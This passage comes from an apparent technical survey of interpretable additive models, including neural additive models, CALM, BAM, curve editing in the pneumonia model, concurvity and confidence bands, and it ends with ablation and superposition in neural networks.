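p = 1 / (1 + e^−sum) = 1 / (1 + e^1.92) ≈ 0.13

The model gives this passenger a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the prediction comes from the term for age and class. Without that term, the sum would be about 0.09 and the probability 52%, so it lowers the chance of survival by about 40 percentage points.

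The same contribution of −2.012 would lower the chance by less for a passenger whose other terms added up to 3, from 95% to 73%, or 22 points. In both cases, it multiplies the odds by 0.13. The height of an additive classifier's curve therefore has a fixed meaning in log-odds, but a reader cannot convert it into percentage points without knowing the rest of the sum.

### Neural additive models

Neural additive models replace each spline or set of trees with a small neural network that takes in one feature and returns one number. The prediction is still a constant plus the sum of these outputs, passed through a link function. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses for comparison a version whose networks each have hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, or about 11,300 parameters per feature. Readers don't need to examine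 these parameters, because each network has a single input and its output can be shown on one plot.

Neural additive models differ from earlier additive models mainly in how they are trained. Gradient descent adjusts all the networks together, whereas backfitting and the Explainable Boosting Machine update one feature's function at a time. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) attribute the interest in neural additive models to splines' difficulty with sharp jumps and interactions. They also say that these models predict less accurately than ordinary neural networks, need many parameters, and become hard to tune as features and interactions multiply. Researchers often leave out higher-order interactions because including them can make the separate effects impossible to identify.

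Training uses shape function dropout to keep the curves identifiable. At each step, it randomly switches off some of the networks, so the others have to predict without them. Thielmann and colleagues show that a network trained this way comes close to the average target at each value of its feature. When features are correlated, that average includes the effects of the other features, as in conditional averaging. For the patients above, switching off each curve half the time would give ±14 for smoking instead of ±10, assuming squared error. Dropout makes the curves more definite, but it also moves the smoking curve towards the ±19 that backfitting started from and then corrected.

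Thielmann and colleagues propose a different compromise, the NAMformer, which adds the outputs of one small network per feature to the output of a transformer that receives all the features. The transformer can learn interactions of any order, so the model is as accurate as a similar black box. But the transformer's contribution has no plot, so the curves for the single features no longer add up to the prediction.

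*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) builds an additive model from trees that gradient descent can train. Each tree starts with a weighted mixture of features, and the weights concentrate during training until the tree uses only one feature, or two in the version with pairs. Training therefore selects the pairs, without a separate procedure such as FAST. Chang and colleagues purify the terms before plotting them, as Lengerich and colleagues recommend.

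### What pairs buy, and what they take away

Hourly bike rentals, an example from the previous section, show how much pairs can improve an additive model. On data covering 17,379 hours, Koike measured the root mean squared error, in rentals per hour, of several models on rows that training had not used:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 141.9 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine without pairs | 99.8 |
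| Explainable Boosting Machine with pairs | 49.4 |
| XGBoost, a black-box tree ensemble | 40.6 |

Adding pairs of features cut the boosting machine's error in half and closed most of its gap with the black box. Chang and colleagues had found nearly the same drop five years earlier, from 100.0 to 50.1, so the result is reliable. Pairs help mainly because a single curve for the hour has to average the opposite patterns of working days and days off.

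Other data contain less interaction to capture. In Chang and colleagues' test on census incomes, pairs raised the AUC only from 0.927 to 0.928.

Pairs make it harder to read the effect of a single feature, such as the hour. *Interpretability-by-Design* fitted a boosting machine with ten pairs to the bike data, and seven of the ten included the hour, so the hour's effect was spread over one curve and seven surfaces. To find how the prediction changes between 8 and 10 am, a reader would have to look up two values on each of the eight plots and add up the differences. The result depends on the temperature, the day and every other feature paired with the hour. On working days, the change ranged from −430 to −257 for the middle 90% of rows.

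The hour's contribution to a single prediction is even harder to state. Purification can determine a unique surface for hour and temperature, but the surface's value still belongs to both features. The analyst could assign half of it to each, as Shapley values do, but that rule doesn't come from the model.

### CALM: several curves per feature

The proposal in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* is a Conditionally Additive Local Model, or CALM, which has no surfaces. Each feature instead has several curves, and simple conditions on the other features select the one that applies:

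g(average target) = constant + f₁ʳ(x₁) + f₂ʳ(x₂) + … + f_dʳ(x_d)

The r marks the region the row falls into, and each feature has its own set of regions. In the simplest version for the bike data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Temperature also has two curves, one for the hours up to 6 am and one for the rest of the day, because it barely matters at night. Humidity interacts little with the other features and has a single curve.

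Regional effects also use such conditions, but they describe a model that already exists. In CALM the regional curves are the model, so nothing remains that they fail to describe. Training takes four steps:

1. Train an accurate black box, by default XGBoost, as a reference model.
2. For each feature, measure the heterogeneity of its individual effect curves in the reference model. Features below the median keep one curve. For each of the others, grow a tree that divides the rows by conditions on the other features, accepting a split only if it lowers heterogeneity by more than 5%. The default depth of two allows at most four curves per feature.
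3. Select which trees to keep. Starting with none, add the tree that most improves an additive imitation of the reference model, and stop when the best remaining tree would explain less than one more percentage point of the variance of its predictions.
4. Fit the curves to the real targets by boosting in rotation, as in the Explainable Boosting Machine, but update each curve using only the rows in its region.

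Step 3 is necessary because an interaction makes the effects of both features vary. In the term 3·X₁·X₂ from the previous section, the tree for X₁ would split on X₂ and the tree for X₂ would split on X₁. The two curves 3·X₁ and −3·X₁ already reproduce the whole term, so the second tree would only add more curves and some double counting.

The reference model only decides where to divide the data, and step 4 fits the curves to real rows, which limits the damage if the reference model extrapolates badly. But CALM cannot find an interaction that the reference model missed. When features are correlated, the split may use either of two near-copies, so a condition such as "temperature above 20" does not show that temperature itself is responsible.

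Because each feature has its own regions, a few curves can express many combinations. If the hour and the temperature have four curves each, those eight curves form 16 additive models, but each curve still learns from about a quarter of the rows if the regions are similar in size.

CALM's developers tested the design on three formulas, using 1,000 rows of data and three independent features between −1 and 1 for each. In the first, the effect of x₃ is a sine curve when x₂ is positive and a cosine curve when it is negative. The second adds a condition on x₁, which changes how fast those curves oscillate. The third contains the product of a function of x₂ and a function of x₃, so the effect of x₃ changes gradually with x₂, with no natural threshold. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that each model explains on held-out rows.

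| Formula | No pairs | With pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Two conditions | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Smooth product | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

CALM has a real advantage on the second formula, which contains an interaction of three features. No sum of pair surfaces can reproduce that interaction, while CALM needs only four ordinary curves. However, the first two formulas both have exactly the kind of threshold that CALM searches for, so they mainly show that the training steps find the right conditions. On the smooth product, a harder test, CALM divided x₃ into four ranges and fitted a curve of x₂ for each. The result came close to the surface but lost some accuracy.

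#### Reading a CALM

On working days, the CALM's prediction falls by 353 rentals between 8 and 10 am, and on days off it rises by 134. These numbers hold for every row, and a reader can get them from one plot. The more accurate model with pairs gives the range described above, because the effect there also varies with temperature and other features. The CALM gives a single number for each type of day partly because it leaves out some of that variation.

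The plot for the hour also has a dotted line between 6 and 7 am. Moving the hour across this line switches both the temperature and the year to their other curves, so the prediction jumps by an amount that the hour's own curve does not include. In the bike model, the jump is between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the row. Part of the hour's effect is therefore on other features' plots, and the hour's plot shows only the direction and range of that part.

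Differences between points on a curve are also more meaningful than the curve's height. CALM centres the curves of a feature jointly, which preserves the gap between the working-day curve and the day-off curve. But the model could move part of that gap into the separate effect of "working day" without changing any prediction. That would alter the figures of +246 and −122 but not the change of −353 between 8 and 10 am.

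#### Size and stability

Those two curves come from the version with trees of depth one, whose error on the bike data is 73.7. The default depth of two lowers the error to 62.4, compared with 100.2 for a boosting machine without pairs and 54.8 for one with ten pairs. At depth two, the hour has four curves, including one for working days in the second year of the data. At depth three it has eight, and the developers concede that a reader can no longer answer questions from them at a glance.

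Over 24 data sets, the default CALM added about eight curves to a plain additive model, which has one per feature. On power plant data it added none, because no tree passed the selection step. On household energy data with 28 features, it added 35. The boosting machine with pairs used about 15 surfaces on average, but its settings fixed that number in advance at 0.9 per feature, so it is weak evidence of how many surfaces the data required. CALM took a median of 21 seconds to train, compared with 4 for a boosting machine without pairs.

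Anyone interpreting the regions also needs to know whether they would reappear if the model were trained on a new sample. To check this, CALM's developers trained the model five times on each data set, leaving out a different fifth of the rows each time, and compared the trees for all 376 features.

| Do the versions agree on … | All five | At least four |
|---|---|---|
| whether the feature has several curves | 77% | 90% |
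| the whole tree of conditions | 71% | 81% |

Resampling the rows at random disturbs the data more, but it lowered these shares by only one to three percentage points. When the same rule recurred, its threshold typically moved by less than a tenth of the feature's standard deviation.

This is better than the previous section's warnings about unstable trees suggest, but the percentages somewhat overstate how stable the splits are. A feature that never splits counts as full agreement, and about half of the features in each data set cannot split because their heterogeneity is below the median. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their rows. The results include no separate figure for the features that had several curves in at least one version, which would be a harder test.

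### BAM: a hill or a valley for each pair

Koike keeps the surfaces but makes them much simpler. He argues that the surfaces of existing models are so irregular that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is already known about the subject, even though every one of them can be plotted. In a Bivariate Additive Model, or BAM, each term is a single hill or valley over two features:

contribution = height × e^(−½ × distance²)

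The distance is measured from the centre of the hill, in units of its width. One width away, the contribution is 61% of the hill's height, and three widths away it is about 1%. A negative height makes a valley. The hill can be rotated and can be steeper on one side than on the other. Eight numbers define it: one for the height, two for the centre, one for the angle and four for the widths.

The *Titanic* model above is a BAM with three terms. The first is a hill centred on women in first class. The second is a valley centred on older passengers in third class, which explains the contribution of −2.012. The third is a hill for women travelling without siblings or a spouse, and it adds a small amount to what the first term gives them. Koike checks the first two terms against historical accounts of who survived, the kind of audit that simple shapes should allow.

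Training also chooses the features. Each axis of a hill starts as a weighted average of all features, and the weight gradually concentrates on a single feature. The algorithm then fixes that choice and keeps adjusting the shape. If both axes end up with the same feature, the term becomes an ordinary curve. The outcome depends on the random starting values, so Koike runs the training ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

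With 15 terms, BAM has an error of 66.0 on the bike data, about two thirds of the way from the boosting machine without pairs (99.8) to the one with them (49.4). Once its features are fixed, 121 numbers describe the model. The restriction reduces accuracy more on Californian house prices, where BAM's error is 0.589, worse than the 0.550 of a boosting machine without pairs. Prices there may depend on location and income in ways that a few smooth hills cannot fit.

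Simple terms also do not guarantee that a feature's effect is simple, because the feature can appear in several of them. In the *Titanic* model, class and sex each appear in two of the three terms. With 15 terms and the 13 features of the bike data, a feature appears in more than two terms on average, so the reader again has to combine several plots. Hills can also overlap, so a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Koike leaves whether the terms are uniquely determined to future work. To support the claim that BAM is easier to grasp, he compares plots but does not test readers.

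### Choosing pairs with a foundation model

A model with surfaces is also easier to read if it has fewer of them, provided they are the right ones. Jia and colleagues try to find the right ones with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a large neural network already trained on many tables, which in TabPFN's case were all synthetic. TabPFN takes the rows of a new table as examples and predicts further rows without more training. It is accurate on small data sets but far too complicated to read.

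TabDistill gives TabPFN the data set and then uses an attribution method called SPEX to examine its prediction for each row. SPEX hides different sets of features, records how the prediction changes, and looks for the few interactions that account for the changes. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across all rows and passes the most frequent ones to an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns their shapes from the data. As in CALM, the black box determines only which parts the final model has.

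Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST on 79 small data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. TabDistill's advantage was clearest when the boosting machine could include only one interaction, and it shrank as the number grew to eight. On one measure of classification accuracy, FAST did slightly better at five and six interactions. These results are average ranks, which do not show how much accuracy a better choice of pairs adds. TabDistill's choices were also somewhat more stable. When the selection used 400 samples instead of 500, TabDistill kept 75% of its eight interactions and FAST kept 60%.

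TabDistill can also propose interactions of three features. In data on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, it found that prices vary with location differently for sport models than for other models. This is an interaction of longitude, latitude and model type, which FAST cannot represent as one term. To show it, Jia and colleagues had to divide the map into four cells and compare the two kinds of car in each. The Explainable Boosting Machine accepts three-feature terms, but Liyanage and Thayasivam note that its global explanations do not display them, so an analyst who adds one for accuracy has to find another way to show its effect.

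## Reading the curves, and correcting a model by them

Someone who knows the subject can compare each curve of an additive model with what they expect and change the model where a curve looks wrong. The best-known example is a pneumonia model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe its history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But a method in the project that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than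 other patients.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home when they needed that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked low-risk because they received extra care. The researchers therefore went ahead with logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma effect by changing one weight.

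Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained a GA2M on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. The model had one term for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers describe two repairs, setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one does not shift the average risk score.

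The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care, but would investigate before editing either term.

The curves made the asthma pattern easy to see and remove, but they could not show that it was an error. The asthma term correctly describes the model, which correctly describes the data. A test on held-out patients would not expose the problem either, because those patients received the same care. It took medical knowledge to recognise that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that treatment explained the low death rate. An equally misleading effect in the expected direction would probably go unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues knew about asthma before they looked at the curves, so the two newly suspected problems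 are better evidence that reading curves can uncover problems, although neither has been confirmed.

### Shapes that come from the records

Reading a curve correctly also requires knowing how the data was recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that staff either didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supports the curve over that range. A value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen likewise marks a missing test, and the model predicts a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy.

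The age curve is easier to interpret. It is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For a patient whose other terms give the baseline risk of 10%, these scores produce predicted risks of 7.8% and 13.6%. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second could also be an artifact of training, since few patients are that old and the curve varied more there between bagging rounds.

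### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing shape functions on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or force it to rise or fall steadily. When forcing a steady rise or fall, the program finds the curve that changes the original least, giving more weight to bins with more rows. It recomputes the model's accuracy after each edit and keeps a history so the user can reverse any change.

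A physician on the team helped edit the pneumonia model. The team set the asthma effect to zero and called this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They also replaced the curve between ages 81 and 87 with a straight line to remove the jump at 86. Above age 100, predicted risk fell to about that of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. This last edit lowered accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients by 0.0004, because the model now classified two survivors as deaths. The edit affected only 28 people in the sample, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether it was a good one.

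The physicians edit models according to their values as well as their knowledge. In a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the predicted risk for children fell when blood pressure was very low. Many such readings are measurement errors, but the physician still assigned them a high risk because missing a case of sepsis is worse than treating a healthy child. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, physicians might lower the predicted risk instead.

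People also disagree about which curves need correcting. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model's score rose as debt went from 0 to 3% of income, and five of the data scientists found this reasonable, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the rise anyway, one because they wanted the curve to move in a single direction and the other because they did not want to penalise people for having no debt.

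### What an edit leaves behind

Setting one term to zero leaves the others unchanged, and they may include part of the effect that the editor wanted to remove. The earlier example of patients with correlated smoking and high blood pressure shows how much can remain. The additive model in that example has effects of ±10 for smoking and ±15 for blood pressure. An analyst who wants to stop it from using smoking might either edit the curve or delete the column and retrain.

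| Model | Average prediction for smokers | Average prediction for non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 14 | 38 |
| Smoking term set to zero | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Smoking column deleted, model retrained | 45.6 | 20.4 | 25.2 |

After the edit, smokers still have higher predictions because more of them have high blood pressure. Deleting the smoking column and retraining leaves a larger difference, because the blood pressure effect rises to ±21 and now includes some of the effect of smoking. Editing therefore removes the effect of smoking better here, but only because the original model had separated the two effects correctly. If training had attributed more of the effect of smoking to blood pressure, setting the smoking term to zero would have removed less of it.

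A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease could likewise still get a lower predicted risk after the asthma edit, because of the lung disease term. GAM Changer lists the features whose values in the selected rows differ most from those in the whole data set. For the patients over 100, sex ranked high on this list because most of them were women. The list shows whom an edit affects, but it does not measure how much of the removed effect remains in other terms, and Wang and colleagues do not report that amount for asthma.

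Deleting a sensitive feature can also make predictions worse for the people the deletion was meant to protect. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, removed sex from a boosting machine that predicts high incomes from census data. The model's loss rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of the other features. Even with the same features, the curves can differ between training algorithms. Chang and colleagues trained additive models with several algorithms on ten data sets. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but their curves were much less alike.

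The differences matter most for the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants in Florida. A model made of splines showed a strong effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while a variant of the boosting machine showed none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but in a third model, which penalises changes in its curves, length of stay had no effect. The three models' AUCs ranged from 0.742 to 0.745, and each model's AUC varied by more than this 0.003 difference between runs.

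The standard boosting machine updates the features in turn, while the variant, otherwise identical, always updates the feature that reduces the error most. Strong features can then absorb what a weaker, correlated feature would have explained, so the effect of race remains in the predictions but no longer shows in the race curve. An auditor who looked only at that curve would conclude that the model ignores race. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread effects over many features for finding bias, though they concede that there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the true causes.

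The kind of curve also matters. In data on intensive care patients, healthier patients often lacked a measurement of how well their lungs take up oxygen, and the average, 332, replaced the missing values. Boosted trees show a sharp drop in predicted risk at exactly 332. A spline smooths out the drop, which distorts its curve and makes it underestimate the risk from about 300 to 600.

Trees have the opposite weakness and can learn jumps where the true curve is smooth. On the same data, the boosted trees' curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, where doctors begin more aggressive treatment. Chang and colleagues attributed the dips to that treatment. But when they replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated from a smooth curve, the trees still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. This weakens the case that the dips in the real data come from treatment.

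### Concurvity

With correlated features, the data may not determine the curves at all. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define concurvity as the existence of functions h for which

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ sum over j ≠ i of hⱼ(xⱼ)

That is, some function of feature i is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the other features. The analyst can then choose any number Δ, add Δ × hᵢ to the curve of feature i, and subtract Δ × hⱼ from each of the others:

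prediction ≈ constant + [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δ × hᵢ(xᵢ)] + sum over j ≠ i of [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δ × hⱼ(xⱼ)]

The additions and subtractions cancel, so the predictions barely change, whatever Δ is. In the wage survey from the first section, if experience always equals age minus schooling minus six, one can add any multiple of age to the age curve and subtract the same multiple of experience, schooling and six from the other terms. Depending on the multiple chosen, the age curve can rise or fall. Most software centres each curve at zero, but this only stops constants from moving between curves.

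Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other features that matter here depend on them:

- X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise
- X₅ = X₃² + noise
- X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise
- Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The noise in the features has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise in the target Y has one of 0.5. The formula for Y uses X₁, X₅ and X₆. But X₅ is almost the same as X₃², so X₅³ is almost the same as X₃⁶, and a flexible curve for X₃ can replace the curve for X₅. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on different sets of features and measured their error on test data:

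| Features used | Error (± standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.5, because of the noise in Y. The two small models' errors differ by about as much as errors vary between runs, so on real data an analyst would have little reason to prefer one model. Yet one attributes part of the target to X₅ and does not use X₃, while the other does the reverse. The second model reflects a real effect, since changing X₃ in this simulation would change Y through X₅, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what acts on Y directly.

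### A penalty, or a set of models

One remedy is to penalise concurvity during training. Zhang and colleagues discuss a method by Siems and colleagues (2023), which minimises

prediction error + λ × average absolute correlation between pairs of shape functions

A larger λ makes the curves less correlated but may make the predictions less accurate, so the analyst tries several values and picks a compromise. According to Siems and colleagues, the penalty can make the curves much more stable with little loss of accuracy.

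Stable curves can still be arbitrary. If two features are identical, the penalised model uses only one of them, and the data give no reason to prefer either. An analyst checking for bias might also end up with a model that uses postcode and leaves out race, a situation Chang and colleagues warn about.

The penalty also measures only linear correlation. A feature spread symmetrically around zero has no linear correlation with its own square, even though it determines that square. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As λ grew, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the contributions of x₁ and x₂ remained unclear. This is a hard test, because the minimum is an interaction that no sum of two curves can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that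 also detects nonlinear dependence.

The other remedy is to show the reader several good models. Researchers call the set of all models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If a curve rises in every model of the set, the reader can be more confident that the rise does not depend on the choice of model. If it rises in some and falls in others, the data are not enough to determine its direction. Zhang and colleagues, citing Zhong and colleagues (2023), consider showing several models the best compromise at present and would let experts in the subject choose among them.

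This leaves the choice to the experts, who may not know which model is right either. The set of models also depends on how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up. In the simulation, a tolerance of 0.01 above the best model's error would include the set with X₅ and exclude the one with X₃, while a tolerance of 0.02 would include both. A reader of the pneumonia model would also have to compare several versions of each of its 56 terms.

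Zhang and colleagues think one stable model may be enough for automated decisions, where predictable behaviour is the main requirement. They advise against relying on a single set of features when the goal is to learn about the data.

### Confidence bands for boosting machines

The choice of sample is a separate source of uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate it for a boosting machine with the bootstrap, which retrains the model on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the curves vary. This is slow and has little theory behind it. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead change the training so that they can calculate the uncertainty directly.

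Where an ordinary boosting machine adds up its trees, Fang and colleagues keep a running average. After tree number b, with learning rate λ,

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

The average converges as training continues, whereas a sum can keep fitting noise. It converges to a shrunken version of the true curve, half the true height when λ is 1, so the method scales the result back up. A second version, which resembles backfitting, avoids the shrinkage.

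In the limit, the height of a curve at any point is a weighted sum of the training targets. With the second version, a 95% confidence band is therefore

height ± 1.96 × σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n training rows and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The software does the calculation on the bins of each feature, so once training is finished the time it takes does not depend on the number of rows.

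Fang and colleagues compared the second version with the bootstrap on simulated additive data with 1,000 rows. Coverage, the share of intervals for the model's output that contained the true value, should be 95%.

| | Bootstrap, 5 features | New method, 5 features | Bootstrap, 20 features | New method, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 95% | 51% | 95% |
| Average width | 0.39 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 3.90 |
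| Prediction error | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Time (seconds) | 26 | 3 | 43 | 12 |

The bootstrap intervals were far too narrow, so error bars like those on many published curves may give false confidence. The new method gives a realistic measure of its uncertainty and is much faster, but its predictions were less accurate in this test. On three of four real data sets its error was close to that of the ordinary boosting machine, and on the fourth its error was 0.142, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary machine.

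The theory behind the bands assumes that the true relationship is additive and that the noise is equally large everywhere. It does not yet cover pair terms or yes-or-no outcomes, so it would not apply to the pneumonia model. Each band also holds for one point at a time, so on average a 95% band misses the true curve at one point in twenty.

The bands do not settle the disagreements caused by concurvity either, because the theory requires features distinct enough for training to tell apart, which rules out near-copies. A band also describes what would happen with new data collected in the same way. New patients from the same hospitals would again include asthmatics who had gone straight to intensive care, and with enough of them the band around the misleading asthma effect would become very narrow.

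### When a curve shows cause and effect

Chang and colleagues warn in the NODE-GAM paper that their curves show association and that any causal claim needs its own study. Readers can easily mistake such a curve for the effect of changing a feature in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019; journal version 2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, work out when a causal reading is justified. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Their argument also covers additive models, because a feature's partial dependence in such a model is its shape function plus a constant.

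Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well, a suitable plot, and enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The diagram has to meet two conditions, together called the back-door criterion:

1. None of the other features in the model is an effect of the feature being studied.
2. The other features block every back-door path, meaning every route between the feature and the target that begins with an arrow into the feature. Such routes usually come from common causes.

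The data must also contain otherwise similar rows with different values of the feature, or the curve will rest on extrapolation.

Zhao and Hastie's example of a justified reading is the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. The other features include crime, industry, distance to highways and home size. Pollution probably does not cause any of these, which meets the first condition, and Zhao and Hastie assume that together the features block all back-door paths. In three black-box models, predicted prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches a high level, about 0.67 on the data's scale, and then drop.

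They call their assumptions subjective judgements and say that a common cause missing from the data could still explain the drop. The first condition may also fail, because the features include the share of lower-class residents, and pollution affects that share if richer people move away from polluted areas.

Zhao and Hastie also give a diagram in which adjusting for a common cause is not enough. X₄ is a cause of both X₁ and the target, so a model for the effect of X₁ has to include it. But X₄ is itself an effect of X₃, which also influences X₁, and of X₅, which also influences the target. Holding X₄ fixed links X₃ and X₅ even if they are independent. For example, if X₃ and X₅ are coin tosses and X₄ is the number of heads, then in rows where X₄ is 1, one coin shows heads exactly when the other shows tails. X₁ then appears related to the target through X₃ and X₅, even if it has no effect.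 A model that contains only X₁ and X₄ therefore gives a misleading curve for X₁, however well it predicts. Adding X₃ or X₅ would solve the problem, but the analyst needs the diagram to know that.

If the feature does affect other features, partial dependence leaves out the effect that passes through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes basing plots for black-box models on causal relationships instead. For example, showing the full effect of parental income on a graduate's salary would mean letting school funding change along with income. This again requires a causal model of how the features affect one another.

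The asthma curve fails the first condition because the pneumonia data also include wheezing, a common symptom of asthma. But meeting both conditions would not have made the model safe to use. Under the hospitals' policy at the time, asthma may actually have lowered the risk of death by getting patients into intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care, and the data contain very little information about that risk because nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive care.

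## Separating and testing the parts of a neural network

The floor-area column in a table of houses means floor area in every row, so a curve of predicted price against floor area has a clear meaning. Positions in images and text have no such fixed meaning. The pixel 40 rows down and 60 across may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, and an effect curve for that pixel would average the two cases. Similarly, the fifth token of a sentence can be a name or a comma. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the order of pixels and words matters.

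Researchers who explain image and language models therefore usually look for parts inside the network. The smallest candidate is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function to produce a value called its activation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call such neurons polysemantic and give superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

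Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own pattern of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. When only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A registers. When B and C occur together, their patterns add up to −1 and 0, and each registers at half strength. The arrangement works well if concepts rarely occur together, but neither neuron represents just one concept, so switching off neuron 1 erases A and also weakens B and C by a quarter.

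### Switching components off

A network's architecture already separates some larger components. Each filter in an image network computes the same small weighted sum at every position in the image. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are blocks of neurons that process each position separately.

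The simplest way to test a component is ablation. The analyst overwrites its weights or output, usually with zeros or its average output, and measures how the network's output changes. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that this does not remove the component, because later layers still receive a value from it, possibly one that never occurred in training. Partial dependence has a similar problem when it tests a model on unrealistic inputs, such as a ten-room house of 30 square metres. Averages are usually less extreme than zeros, but they can also be unrealistic. For example, a component that always outputs either 1 or 3 never outputs its average, 2.

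### Two components that cover for each other

Suppose a network's output is 5 when components A and B both work. The output stays at 5 if we switch off, or ablate, either one alone, but it drops to 1 if we ablate both. An analyst who ablated the components only one at a time would measure zero effect for each and conclude that neither matters, although together they account for 4 of the 5 units. Relative to the intact network, the entire 4-unit drop is due to the interaction between A and B.

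Other ways of measuring give other answers:

| Measurement | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one, leave the other on | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off both, then restore one | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value (average over both orders) | 2 | 2 |
| Linear fit, each off in half of the trials | 2 | 2 |
| Linear fit, each off in 5% of the trials | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All of these are correct, but they measure slightly different things. In the last row, switching off A matters only in the 5% of trials where B is also off, so its average effect is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The fit would predict a drop of 0.4 for switching off both, a tenth of the true drop of 4.

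Ablating pairs of components would reveal redundancy between them, but a network with 22,720 filters has about 258 million pairs, and a third component might compensate for the loss of the first two.

### Fitting a model to random ablations

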